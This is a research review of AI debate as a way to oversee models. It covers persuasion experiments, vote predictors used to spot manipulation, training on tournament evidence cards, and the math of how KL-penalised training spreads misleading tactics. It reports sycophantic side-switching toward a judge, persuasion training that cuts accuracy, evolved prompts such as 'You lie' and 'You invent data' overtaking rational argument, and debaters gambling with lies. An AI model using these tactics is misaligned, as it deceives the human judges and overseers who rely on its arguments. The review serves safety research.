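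A debater could use vote predictions to choose between possible speeches, and a detector could use them to look for manipulation. For instance, the detector could flag a passage that greatly changes the predicted vote but adds no reason or evidence. On questions with known answers, it could also flag debates where the predicted vote favors the wrong answer, and a person could then examine what misled the judge.

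Researchers have mostly tested the persuader's side of this, using predictors separate from the persuading model. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a listener's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and the predictor picked one. For the Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. For models that had already been through a commercial developer's training, persuasion increased by only about 0.63 points on average.

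The chosen replies also contained more information, with about one extra checkable claim per conversation for the Llama models. Inaccuracy may have been a side effect of the added information. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. So in this case, the predictor seems to have favoured replies with more claims, much as tournaments do.

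In Han and colleagues' experiments, the persuader first listed likely objections to its position. A small separate classifier then predicted how far the listener agreed with each objection, and the persuader received these predictions in its prompt. The predictions helped the Qwen model only after training. Before it, the average shift was 8.18 points with the predictions and 8.44 without them. After reinforcement learning with the predictions, the shift was 19.19 points, or 14.47 when the researchers withheld them.

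The trained persuader conceded points and answered objections in advance more often than the original model, and relied less on emotional rhetoric. These changes may be an improvement, but Han and colleagues measured agreement, which a persuader can also win with false claims. The listeners in these experiments were also AI models.

Neither experiment used debates with an opponent or tested the predictor as a detector. Predicting debate verdicts may also be harder than predicting one listener's opinion. *DebateBench* (2025) gave three models transcripts of human debates and the official judging manual of the World Universities Debating Championship. OpenAI's o1 was the best of the three at ranking speakers, but it did not reliably predict either the rankings or the verdicts. All three models date from 2024 and had no special training for the task, so current models may do better.

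The data are another obstacle. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues write in *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate* that debate datasets rarely record the speeches, the evidence and the judge's decision together. They propose collecting all three, along with the judge's reasons, to study how traits such as confidence and verbosity affect verdicts. The proposal has no experimental results yet.

### What evidence files teach

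Roush, Shabazz and colleagues (2024) published 3,512,280 documents in *OpenDebateEvidence* that American high-school and college debaters had shared on a website called OpenCaseList. About two thirds come from policy debate and most of the rest from Lincoln-Douglas. Each document is a "card", a piece of quoted evidence that a debater prepared for a round.

A card consists of a source text, a citation and a "tag", the debater's one-line summary of what the source proves. One card from a 2022 college tournament has the tag "Biodiversity loss causes human extinction" above an article from 2018. The debater also underlines the useful parts of the text and highlights the words to read aloud. Labels show which speech the card belongs to and what kind of argument it supports.

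Roush and colleagues fine-tuned several models to write the tag from the source text. They scored the results with ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference. Training on a million examples raised Llama 3 8B's score from 25.4 to 32.2. Its score for summarising US legislation also rose, from 42.4 to 48.2, so it seems to have learned something about summarising in general. In other tests, fine-tuning on the cards raised its accuracy at identifying the type of argument from 74.5% to 81.2%, and at telling affirmative from negative evidence from 79.5% to 87.1%.

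A higher summarisation score may mean that the model has picked up the debaters' slant, since the score measures similarity to the tags, which Roush and colleagues describe as biased summaries. The score could equally rise because the model has learned the short, blunt style of a tag. Separating these explanations would require checking whether the model's summaries claim more than the sources do. Neither word overlap nor the researchers' ratings of quality and support measure this directly.

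Journalists and academics wrote most of the words in a card, and the debater selects and frames them. Debaters often write the tag first and then look for a supporting source. Roush and colleagues say that almost all of the evidence is truthful but that it may leave out important information that doesn't help the argument. A model could learn from this to mislead with accurate quotations, by deciding on the conclusion first and omitting whatever doesn't fit.

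A model trained on evidence files would learn much less about answering an opponent. A card doesn't include the speeches so far (h in the notation above), and it contains no cross-examination, concessions under pressure or complaints that the other side failed to respond. A model would have to learn these from transcripts, and we can't tell from evidence files whether it would pick up evasive replies along with good ones.

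Popular cards also appear many times in the files. When the researchers removed near-duplicates and incomplete entries, only 692,989 documents were left. Training on the full collection would give the most weight to the evidence that debaters reuse most, which may be good evidence or just useful for winning. There is no way to tell which from the files, because they have columns for the side, the opponent and the judge, but not for the winner.

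## Do language models argue like competitive debaters before any debate training?

Chat models can already do some of what debate tournaments reward, such as filling a conversation with factual claims, attacking an opponent's case and adapting to a judge. But they often do so because a prompt asks them to, and people who run AI debates complain that the models agree with each other too readily. Nearly all the evidence comes from models that have gone through assistant training, so it can't show directly what they learned from debate text in pretraining.

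### Taking the judge's side

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, held debates on questions with no agreed answer. They first asked 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, five times each to four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model's most frequent answer counted as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer.

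Before a debate, a model read a description of the judge and chose which side to defend. The researchers wrote each description to clash with the model's earlier answer. For example, a model that had put duty above revenge might read that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side the judge would probably favour. They rarely switched when they had no information about the judge.

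Competitive debaters also adapt to judges, but they don't choose their side. Assistant training could explain the switching just as well, because it can make a model sycophantic, or too ready to agree with the person it is talking to. Picking the easier side is also a sensible way to persuade someone, wherever the model learned it. The two OpenAI models switched more often when they expected an opponent, while Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, where a model argues to the judge alone. If habits from competitive debate caused the switching, one might expect all four models to switch more often when they faced an opponent.

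### Why did the better arguments lose?

The actual judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with instructions to be objective rather than play the character in the description. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In simultaneous debates, each side wrote its speech without seeing the other's speech from that round. In sequential debates, the second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest speech and also spoke last. The second speaker won significantly more than half of the sequential debates in all but one pairing of models. A tournament debater might exploit this by saving the best point for last, but Carro and colleagues don't report whether the models did.

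All four models won more often when they defended their own prior belief, but another model, GPT-5-chat, generally rated their arguments against it as clearer and more relevant. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same debater had made for and against the debater's belief, without being told which was which. The arguments against the belief also contained more evidence and more attacks on the opponent.

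Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with human lying, which takes effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, though they doubt the comparison carries over to AI. The judge's own opinions may be a simpler explanation. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. If it shared many of the debaters' moral views, a model that defended its own belief was often defending the judge's belief too. A model arguing against that belief would have needed more evidence and more attacks, and might still have lost. The researchers didn't measure the judge's beliefs, so this explanation is untested. The experiment also had no human judges.

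### Does a flood of facts resemble tournament debating?

Hackenburg and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) compared several ways of making models more persuasive on political issues. Training them to persuade made them as much as 51% more persuasive, and better instructions as much as 27%. Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than one percentage point.

Instructions to supply facts and evidence were the most effective. They moved listeners' opinions by 10.60 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.34 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. They also worked better than instructions that drew on the rhetoric of UK Parliament debates.

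The emphasis on facts made the models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under these instructions and fewer than 10 under the others. Its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The instructions may not make every model more persuasive, since other researchers later found that asking for information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less persuasive.

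In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters and the models each held text conversations about British policy with members of the public. The debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them, but the models moved opinions 4.6 points further.

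Forty-three of the debaters returned after about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them see what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the models to the debaters' message length and writing speed.

The table uses figures from the 2026 study. The debaters' claim count and the last column are rough calculations from its averages.

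| Persuader | Words per message | Messages per conversation | Claims per conversation | Claims per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without limits | 294 | 6.5 | 37 | 1.9 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 6.4 | 12 | 3.4 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 1.7 |

The unrestricted models made about eight times as many claims as the coached debaters, mainly because they wrote much more. Per word, they made only slightly more claims. When the models had to be brief, they made more claims per word, much as debaters do when their time is limited.

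Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims a group made predicted how persuasive it was very closely (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit), and better than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the restricted models made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and were no more persuasive.

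Tournament debating is analogous in that making many claims helps a speaker even if some of them are weak. Listeners in the 2026 study could barely tell when a persuader was making things up, and a tournament judge may likewise credit a weak argument that nobody has answered. But the researchers had told the models to provide information, so the experiment shows what they can do on request, not what they do unprompted. The models also had no opponent who could run out of time to reply, as a tournament debater does.

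Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little to the effect, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. A debate judge who did that would reward making many claims, even with an opponent present.

### How do models compare with debaters on the same evidence?

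Wu, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate*, made a more direct comparison. They took 30 evidence cards by college policy debaters and gave a GPT-4 model the same source texts. They told the model to choose the key passages and write a tag as if it were a student preparing for a debate. The prompt didn't mention rhetorical technique.

The model's cards cited experts about as often as the students' did (67% and 70% of cards) and appealed to fear at a similar rate (40% and 37%). Some similarity was likely, since the model and the students worked from the same texts. But 97% of the students' cards contained cause-and-effect reasoning, compared with 37% of the model's. The model relied more on plain facts, which appeared in 47% of its cards and 20% of the students'.

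The model's tags averaged 71 words, while the students' averaged 16, even though the prompt gave the model typical lengths to follow. Debaters keep tags short because their speeches are timed, and the model seems not to have learned this habit, or at least didn't apply it here. The sample is small and covers only one resolution, and more recent models may do better.

A system with enough support can argue in full tournament style. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, which takes part in complete policy debates, and reports that expert coaches preferred its arguments and evidence. But DeepDebater repeatedly searches the evidence cards in OpenDebateEvidence and revises what it writes, so its style may come from those cards and its designers' instructions rather than from the underlying model.

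### Are chat models too agreeable to debate?

A former debating champion who now works on AI debate reports that models are too eager to agree, and that they struggle to take on a debater's incentives and argue with passion or aggression. This is his impression from running debates, and he gives no count of how often it happens. Some researchers design their experiments around the same concern. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each had to keep its arguments consistent with a broad position on the topic, because the researchers feared that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards a shared view and express it in different words.

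Models also give way in multi-agent debate, a related set-up in which several models discuss a question to improve their answers. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) reports that sycophancy between models can make them agree too early and leave the group less accurate than a single model. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), models changed right answers to wrong ones after reading each other's reasoning, and a prompt that rewarded correct answers didn't appear to reduce these changes. But models in these discussions are free to change their minds, so they might still hold a position when the rules require them to defend an assigned side.

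Assistant training may have replaced combative habits from pretraining, or it may only mask them. If the habits are only masked, a modest amount of training to win could bring them back quickly, whereas the model would have to relearn habits that had been replaced. Researchers could investigate this by running the same debates with a model from before and after assistant training, then giving both versions a little combative training to see which tactics return. If a tactic returned much faster than the model learned a comparable new one, that would suggest masking.

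An agreeable model can still have some debating habits, since it can politely concede a point and still redefine a key term or make more claims than anyone can check. In the 2026 persuasion study, the AI persuaders used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than the humans did, and their advantage didn't depend on sounding certain. A developer who looked only for aggression could miss a polite model that misleads the judge.

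### Could these habits come from human debates?

To find out how much debate text contributes, one would have to remove it and keep everything else the same. Let r(D, A) be how often a model uses a tactic after pretraining on data D and assistant training A. If D′ is the same data without debate text, the contribution of that text is

r(D, A) − r(D′, A).

Measuring how debate text affects the way models argue would require pretraining one model with it and one without, giving both the same assistant training, and running the same debates with each. No published study appears to have done this. Existing experiments mostly compare different prompts, different finished models, or models with people, and none of these comparisons isolates the effect of debate text.

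One comparison in the 2025 study does show that later training can matter a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and March 2025 that they say differed only in what OpenAI did after pretraining. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. In the notation above, A changed while D stayed fixed, so a difference in debate text can't explain these gaps. The later training might still have brought out something the model had learned from human argument.

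Journalism, advertising and encyclopedias could also teach a model to pile up facts. Assistant training might encourage the same habit if people prefer long, informative answers. A model also might not need examples of evasion or misleading framing to use them, since the human players in OpenAI's game resorted to both when they had to defend a wrong answer.

Even an experiment that removed tournament transcripts from the training data would be hard to interpret, because the remaining courtroom speeches and online quarrels contain many of the same tactics. Removing those too might make the model worse at arguing in general, and it might then use a tactic less often only because it had become less capable.

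An easier test would be to look for mannerisms that are rare outside tournaments, such as calling every reason "structural". If a model did this far more often in debates than in other persuasive writing, it would probably have learned the habit from debaters. But that would be only weak evidence that its misleading tactics also came from debaters, because people mislead each other in every kind of argument.

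## How does training to win change a habit the model starts with?

How much debate training changes a model's use of a tactic depends on how often the tactic wins compared with the alternatives, how often the model used it at the start, and how strongly a KL penalty holds the model to its starting policy. If the opponent never changes, one formula relates the change to these three factors.

### The formula

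Let π₀ be the starting policy, r(y) the reward for speech y and β the strength of the KL penalty. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

average r(y) − β × KL(π, π₀).

KL(π, π₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y) / π₀(y)] over the speeches that the new policy writes. It is zero when the two policies match, and it grows as the model writes speeches that the starting policy would rarely have written. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

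π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. They compare this to Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight.

Now suppose that a win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns 0, that every speech using a certain tactic has the same chance of winning, and that all other speeches share a different chance. Z then cancels out:

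new odds = old odds × exp((win rate with the tactic − win rate without it) / β).

In one invented case, a tactic appears in 5% of speeches before training, so its odds are 1 to 19. Speeches with the tactic win 60% of the time, and other speeches win 45%. With β at 0.05, the exponent is 0.15 / 0.05 = 3, so training multiplies the odds by exp(3), or about 20. The new odds are about 20 to 19, which means the tactic now appears in 51% of speeches. The table gives the results for other invented cases.

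| Starting share | Win rate with / without the tactic | Share at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.05 | Share at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% / 45% | 19% | 51% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 60% / 45% | 0.4% | 2% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 40% / 50% | 20% | 8% | under 0.01% |

When the penalty is strong, a tactic's starting share matters a great deal. At β = 0.05, the same advantage brings the common tactic to half of all speeches but leaves the rare one at 2%. When the penalty is weak, either tactic becomes dominant if it has that advantage, so the outcome depends on what the judge rewards.

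The protection from a low starting share is also easy to lose by lowering β. The tactic that starts at 5% reaches half of all speeches when β falls to about 0.051, and the one that starts at 0.1% does so at about 0.022. A developer who removed 98% of a bad tactic's uses from the starting policy could therefore cancel the benefit by cutting β by slightly more than half.

Training to win makes losing tactics less likely but doesn't eliminate them. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a model trained with a KL penalty keeps some probability on every action that its starting policy allowed. A tactic that one judge punished could therefore become more likely again if a later judge rewarded it.

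Short training has much the same effect as a strong KL penalty. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from its start. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses an idealised form of learning in which the log of the ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly. If each step changes this log ratio in proportion to the difference in reward, training twice as long has the same effect on the odds as halving β, the strength of the penalty.

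Developers can also change the reference model during training. In one phase of the experiments in *ARMOR* (2026), the KL penalty measured distance from the best model so far instead of the original one. Each reset applies the formula again from the new starting point. With β at 0.05, and assuming that training reaches the optimum every time, the tactic that began at 0.1% would rise over three rounds to 2%, then 29%, then 89%. A penalty that looks strong in any one round may therefore do little to preserve the original habits.

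### A higher win rate doesn't guarantee that a tactic spreads

In practice, speeches that use the same tactic differ in their chance of winning. At the other extreme, suppose the judge is perfectly predictable, so each speech is certain either to win or to lose. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as β shrinks, the best policy approaches the starting policy with all the losing outputs removed, which is the same as imitating only the winners. The tactic that starts in 5% of speeches and wins 60% of the time, against 45% for other speeches, would then rise only to 6.6%, however small β became.

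If every speech with the tactic has a 60% chance of winning, the model can win more only by using the tactic more often. If instead particular speeches are certain to win, the model can learn to write those, and many of them don't contain the tactic.

Training can make a tactic less common even when its average win rate is higher than that of other speeches. Suppose every speech with the tactic has a 60% chance of winning. Of the other speeches, a quarter have a 90% chance and the rest have 30%, for an average of 45%. At β = 0.05, the tactic falls from 5% of speeches to about 0.05%, because training mostly increases the share of the strong quarter. Predicting what will happen to a misleading tactic requires comparing it with the best honest speeches, because comparing it with the average of all honest speeches can give the wrong prediction.

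Training may not reach these optima in practice. Dymetman argues that when a model can't represent the ideal policy exactly, lowering β pushes the model towards a small number of winning outputs. One of his toy examples has five possible outputs, three of them valid. One policy stays close to the ideal mixture and gives a valid output 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single output and is valid 98% of the time. With a small enough β, the second policy scores higher.

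The KL penalty does little to prevent this. As *ARMOR* explains, the usual form of the penalty grows when a model writes things its reference policy would rarely write, but not when the model stops writing things the reference policy often wrote. A model can therefore settle on a "shortcut" already in the reference policy with little penalty. In debate, a stock phrase copied from tournaments might spread to nearly every speech because it was in the speeches that training converged on, even if nobody found it persuasive.

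### The opponent learns too

The win rates in the formula are fixed, but in self-play they change as the opponent changes. Suppose a debater falsely claims that the other side never answered a point. A speech with this claim wins 60% of debates if the opponent doesn't correct it and 30% if the opponent does, while other speeches win 50%. The speech with the false claim wins more often than other speeches until opponents correct it a third of the time. After that, the exponent in the formula turns negative, and training makes the claim rarer.

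An opponent that corrects a false claim has less space for its own case, so learning to correct it is worthwhile only while the claim is fairly common. Self-play could remove a tactic inherited from human debaters by teaching opponents to correct it, but it might instead leave the tactic at an intermediate frequency, where debaters would gain nothing by using it or correcting it more often.

Win rates in self-play can also hide how well a tactic works. When a model debates a copy of itself and both have an equal chance at each side, its overall win rate is 50% whatever it does. Once nearly every speech uses a tactic, debaters who use it will win about half the time, even if a debater who gave it up would lose badly.

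The formula also accounts for every speech the model could write, but reinforcement learning only learns from the speeches it actually writes. Suppose a tactic appears in one speech in a million and has the same advantage as before, 60% to 45%. At β = 0.01, the formula gives it a final share of 77%. But 50,000 speeches from the starting policy have only about a 5% chance of including the tactic even once, and training can't reward a tactic that never appears.

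Human transcripts may matter most when they lead the model to occasionally try a tactic it would never have tried otherwise. Training could then make that tactic more common if the judge favors it. But leaving a tactic out of the transcripts doesn't guarantee that the model won't learn it. A model can reach an unlikely style through small changes, for instance by becoming slightly more emphatic each time emphasis wins.

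### Does the starting point wash out?

Researchers who train debaters have proposed a loose distinction between initialisation and core dynamics. Initialisation covers the model's starting weights and the prompts that tell it how to debate. The core dynamics come mainly from the order of turns and the judge's criteria for choosing a winner. On this view, the core dynamics determine which stable outcomes exist and how training moves towards them, while initialisation affects which one training reaches.

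The researchers who drew the distinction are more interested in the core dynamics because they suspect that the effects of initialisation may fade as developers use more computing power for reinforcement learning. They still expect the starting point to matter in small experiments. Their own training runs produced similar misleading criticism under two different judges, but both runs began with the same model, so they can't tell us how a different starting model would have affected the result.

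The formula partly supports them. If one tactic wins more often than the alternatives and the model tries it often enough, its starting share almost stops mattering when the penalty is weak. But when two ways of arguing win equally often, the exponent is zero and their relative frequency stays where imitation put it, however weak the penalty. Training to win therefore creates no pressure to remove a mannerism that judges ignore. This would be harmless for a verbal tic, but would matter more if the habit misled people in ways that the training judge's verdicts didn't reflect.

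Training may also have more than one possible equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither debater can improve on by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, each side's expected score is the same at every equilibrium. The debaters might be honest in one equilibrium and misleading in another. If so, we couldn't tell from the win rate which one training had reached, and the human examples might have determined which one it reached.

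Training sometimes hardly changes the model. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested a variant of debate in which one model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks which claim to examine next, ideally the one the estimator is most wrong about. At the end, a stronger model checks a simple claim. In theory this rewards honest argument. Guan and Hou started with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it as the prover with a KL penalty.

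The prover's distance from its starting policy barely changed during training, and its average reward stayed negative. Guan and Hou conclude that a prover with frozen weights would probably have behaved much the same. Models with three and eight billion parameters showed no clear learning either.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn. Their experiments can't establish that, because the models were small, the debates were shallow, the rewards were only weakly related to correctness, and the prover was updated only once every five rounds. But the result shows that a starting policy can persist through debate training simply because the reward signal is too poor to change it.

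### Cycles and gambles

Even a good reward signal might not lead to a stable result. Irving and colleagues worried that debaters could get stuck in a cycle. Both learn to be honest and to point out flaws. Once there are no lies left to expose, they forget how to expose them. One debater then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

An inherited tactic could come back in this way after seeming to disappear. In the table, a losing tactic that starts in 40% of speeches still appears in 8% at β = 0.05. If opponents stopped checking for it, those speeches would begin to win and the tactic would spread again. A developer who measured the tactic only once, at the end of training, might do so at a low point in the cycle.

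One remedy is to train a debater against a pool of opponents saved at different stages of training, so that it keeps facing old tricks. The first AlphaGo used such a pool, but later versions didn't need one. Irving and colleagues caution that a pool isn't guaranteed to work, and they know of no theory explaining why self-play should settle on optimal play.

They also worry about a debater that is losing. A Go player who is behind may start a large fight. This makes the final score worse on average but improves the chance of winning, and the size of a defeat doesn't matter. Debaters scored only on whether they win have the same incentive to take risks when behind.

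Suppose the judge's final impression is a number that follows a bell curve, and the debater wins if it is above zero. If careful argument gives an average of −1 with a standard deviation of 1, the debater wins 16% of the time. If reckless argument lowers the average to −1.5 but raises the standard deviation to 3, the debater wins 31% of the time.

A debater can gamble usefully by searching for a subtle argument that might turn out to be important, or can gamble by lying and hoping that nobody notices. Assigning sides probably makes this worse, because the debater defending the wrong answer will often be behind and so have more reason to gamble. Human debaters have faced the same incentive, so their transcripts may well contain examples of how to gamble.

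Irving and colleagues suggest having the judge give one debater a score between −1 and 1 and the opponent the negative of that score. A gamble that lowers a debater's average score would then lower its average reward. Averaging several yes-or-no votes, as Kenton and colleagues do, wouldn't have this effect, because the expected share of votes equals the chance of winning a single vote. Scoring demands more of the judge than voting does, because the judge has to say how much better one side was.

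### Can imitation continue during debate training?

Bootstrapping uses human examples only at the beginning. In *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, Evan Hubinger proposed keeping an imitation target throughout. His starting point was amplification, in which a model learns to imitate the answers that a person gives with the model's help. He suggested having two of these assisted people debate each other and training the model on both the result of the debate and the person's answers. In its simplest form, training would maximise

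debate reward − λ × (distance between the model's answer and the assisted person's answer),

along with a separate penalty for dangerous behaviour. A large λ makes the process mostly imitation, and a small one makes it mostly debate. A developer could also change λ gradually during training.

Rohin Shah objected in the comments that this might lose the main benefit of debate. The argument for debate is that self-play leads to the game's equilibrium, where honesty is the best strategy. Shah saw nothing that would force the combined procedure to reach that equilibrium. Hubinger replied that the debate reward was still zero-sum and would lead to the equilibrium if the developer gradually removed the imitation term.

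Shah answered that the people involved wouldn't behave as though they were in a zero-sum game, and gave rock-paper-scissors as an example. Normally the best strategy is to play each move a third of the time. But suppose a model advises a person who dislikes paper and plays rock instead a third of the time the model recommends paper. The model should now recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%, so that the person plays each equally often. The best advice differs from the best play, so an argument about honest debaters may not apply to models that work through a person.

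Hubinger accepted the point but wasn't very worried, because he mostly wanted the process to end in amplification. He also expected the model and the assisted person to become nearly identical in the limit, which would restore the original equilibrium.

A similar objection applies to ordinary debate training with a KL penalty. As long as the penalty's weight, β, is above zero, the best policy is a compromise between winning and staying close to the starting model. Even if honesty were the best strategy in the game itself, a model that began with misleading habits would keep some of them. Hubinger's imitation target is safer in this respect than tournament transcripts, because it consists of people trying to answer a question with help. Training that always pulled the model towards tournament speeches would keep reinforcing the tactics a developer wanted to remove.

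### What do Go and Diplomacy suggest?

AlphaGo Zero became stronger than its predecessor without using human examples, which is an encouraging precedent for training without them. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero, a later program that also learned by self-play, as their debate model with the rules of Go in place of the human judge. A novice can tell who won a game of Go by counting the score, even if they understood none of the moves.

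The rules of Go determine the winner without error, so a move that reliably wins is a good move by definition, and more self-play could only correct the errors in human play. Debate judges can make mistakes, so a speech that reliably wins may be a good argument or may exploit a weakness in the judge.

In Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances, agents that learn only by playing copies of themselves can develop conventions that human players don't share, and then do badly among people. Researchers at Meta therefore trained agents with a penalty for moving away from a model of human play. Debate has a similar problem, since a person has to follow the arguments. But unlike Diplomacy, where the position on the board determines the winner, a debate is decided by a person, whose opinion can be misled by habits the model copied from people.

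### Which tactics did well when debate strategies evolved?

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) compared whole families of tactics under pressure to win. The experiment changed the debaters' instructions but not the models' weights, so it only loosely resembles debate training. As in the experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, the debaters argued about a short story that the judge hadn't seen. Copies of the same Qwen 2.5 model played both debater and judge.

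The researchers began with 35 short strategy prompts, five in each of seven families: rationality, authority, social proof, sympathy, emotional appeal, deception and deliberately inept persuasion. The deception prompts included "You lie" and "You invent data". The strategies competed in tournaments and received Elo ratings, which measure strength from results, as in chess. In each pairing, both strategies argued the right and the wrong answer, and each spoke first and second. The researchers then replaced the weaker half of each family with new prompts that a model wrote using the survivors as inspiration. In the inept family, they removed the strongest prompts instead. The process ran for 20 generations.

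Selection took place within each family, so none could die out, and the ratings show only which families became more persuasive. In the example Reedi and colleagues describe, which used a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 questions, rationality improved the most at first and passed 750 points by the sixteenth generation, but deception overtook it in the last two generations.

The deception prompts also changed. In a published sample, the later ones mostly told the debater to present itself as the leading authority, cite specific achievements and emphasise a broad consensus, although a blunt prompt, "You try to manipulate", was still there in the fifteenth generation. The instructions about authority and consensus resemble the authority and social-proof families, so the family names are only a rough guide to what the debaters were doing.

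Strategies with higher ratings also tended to produce more accurate verdicts. In a run with the same model size and ten questions, the correlation between rating and accuracy on new questions was 0.89. That correlation covers all seven families, and the deliberately inept prompts could account for part of it by doing badly on both measures. It also doesn't show that the most persuasive deceptive prompts helped the judge reach accurate verdicts.

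For comparison, the researchers evolved pairs of strategies for truth, which succeeded when the judge chose the right answer. They then measured how much accuracy fell between the questions used for selection and new ones. Accuracy fell less for the strategies evolved to persuade in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of selection questions. The largest difference, 13.94 percentage points, came from the 7-billion-parameter model with only three questions. With 100 questions, the differences were between 0.6 and 3.2 points, and for the 32-billion-parameter model accuracy fell less for the strategies evolved for truth.

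A small drop doesn't by itself mean high accuracy. The strategies evolved for truth often did better on the questions used for selection, but the strategies evolved for persuasion frequently matched or beat them on new questions. Reedi and colleagues still advise against optimising for persuasion alone, because it can encourage deception.

Every family started with the same number of prompts, so the study can't show whether a common tactic has an advantage over a rare one. The late change in the lead suggests that checking a debater early in training could mislead. After 16 generations, an observer of that run would have concluded that training to win favoured rational argument.

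## What happened when a model learned from human debaters and then from self-play?

In 2023 and 2024, researchers at New York University trained a small model first on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then through self-play. After self-play, the model won more often, quoted more from the source text and led its judge to slightly more accurate verdicts. But the researchers didn't report running the same training without the human transcripts, so the work can't show how much the model inherited from them.

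### The human debates

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people to act as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience, and three of the six researchers who took part had also competed. People with tournament experience therefore probably wrote most of the speeches that the model later imitated.

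Each debate was about a science-fiction story of roughly 28,000 characters that only the debaters could read. One debater defended the right answer to a question about the story, and the other defended the most tempting wrong answer. The questions were hard, and readers who had only 45 seconds to look at the story had mostly got them wrong.

The judge first gave each answer a probability. Both debaters wrote opening speeches without seeing each other's, then took turns. Between rounds, the judge could ask questions and chose whether to continue or end the debate. Each speech could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotation. Software highlighted words copied exactly from the story, so the judge knew the quotes were real, but the debaters chose what to quote.

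A debater's score was log₂ p, where p was the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. If the judge finished at 90% for the right answer, the debater defending it scored −0.15 and the opponent scored −3.32. Raising the judge's probability for the wrong answer from 10% to 20% would have added one point to the opponent's score, so debaters had an incentive to mislead the judge even when they would probably lose. The judge's score was log₂ of their final probability for the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Participants received hourly pay regardless of their scores, but leaderboards ranked them in each role.

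For comparison, the researchers also ran consultancies, in which only one person argued to the judge, with twice the space a debater had. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. In further sessions, GPT-4 served as debater or consultant, and people judged all of them.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Quoted characters per round (limit 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
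| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

The ten-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The team added consultancy partway through the project, so the mix of people differed between settings. Earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues on the same dataset found no benefit from debates of one or two turns, but their judges could skim the story for 90 seconds.

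Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, did so only 13% of the time when prompted to play the same role. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may have been part of the reason. The humans' skill at misleading judges made their transcripts both more useful and riskier for teaching a model to debate.

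### How dishonest debaters tried to win

The study doesn't count how often debaters used each tactic, but it describes some of them. In feedback sessions, participants noted that a dishonest consultant who was asked for evidence on the other side could say the story contained none. Seeming cooperative could also help, especially with a suspicious judge. Judges learned not to trust a consultant just for engaging with their questions.

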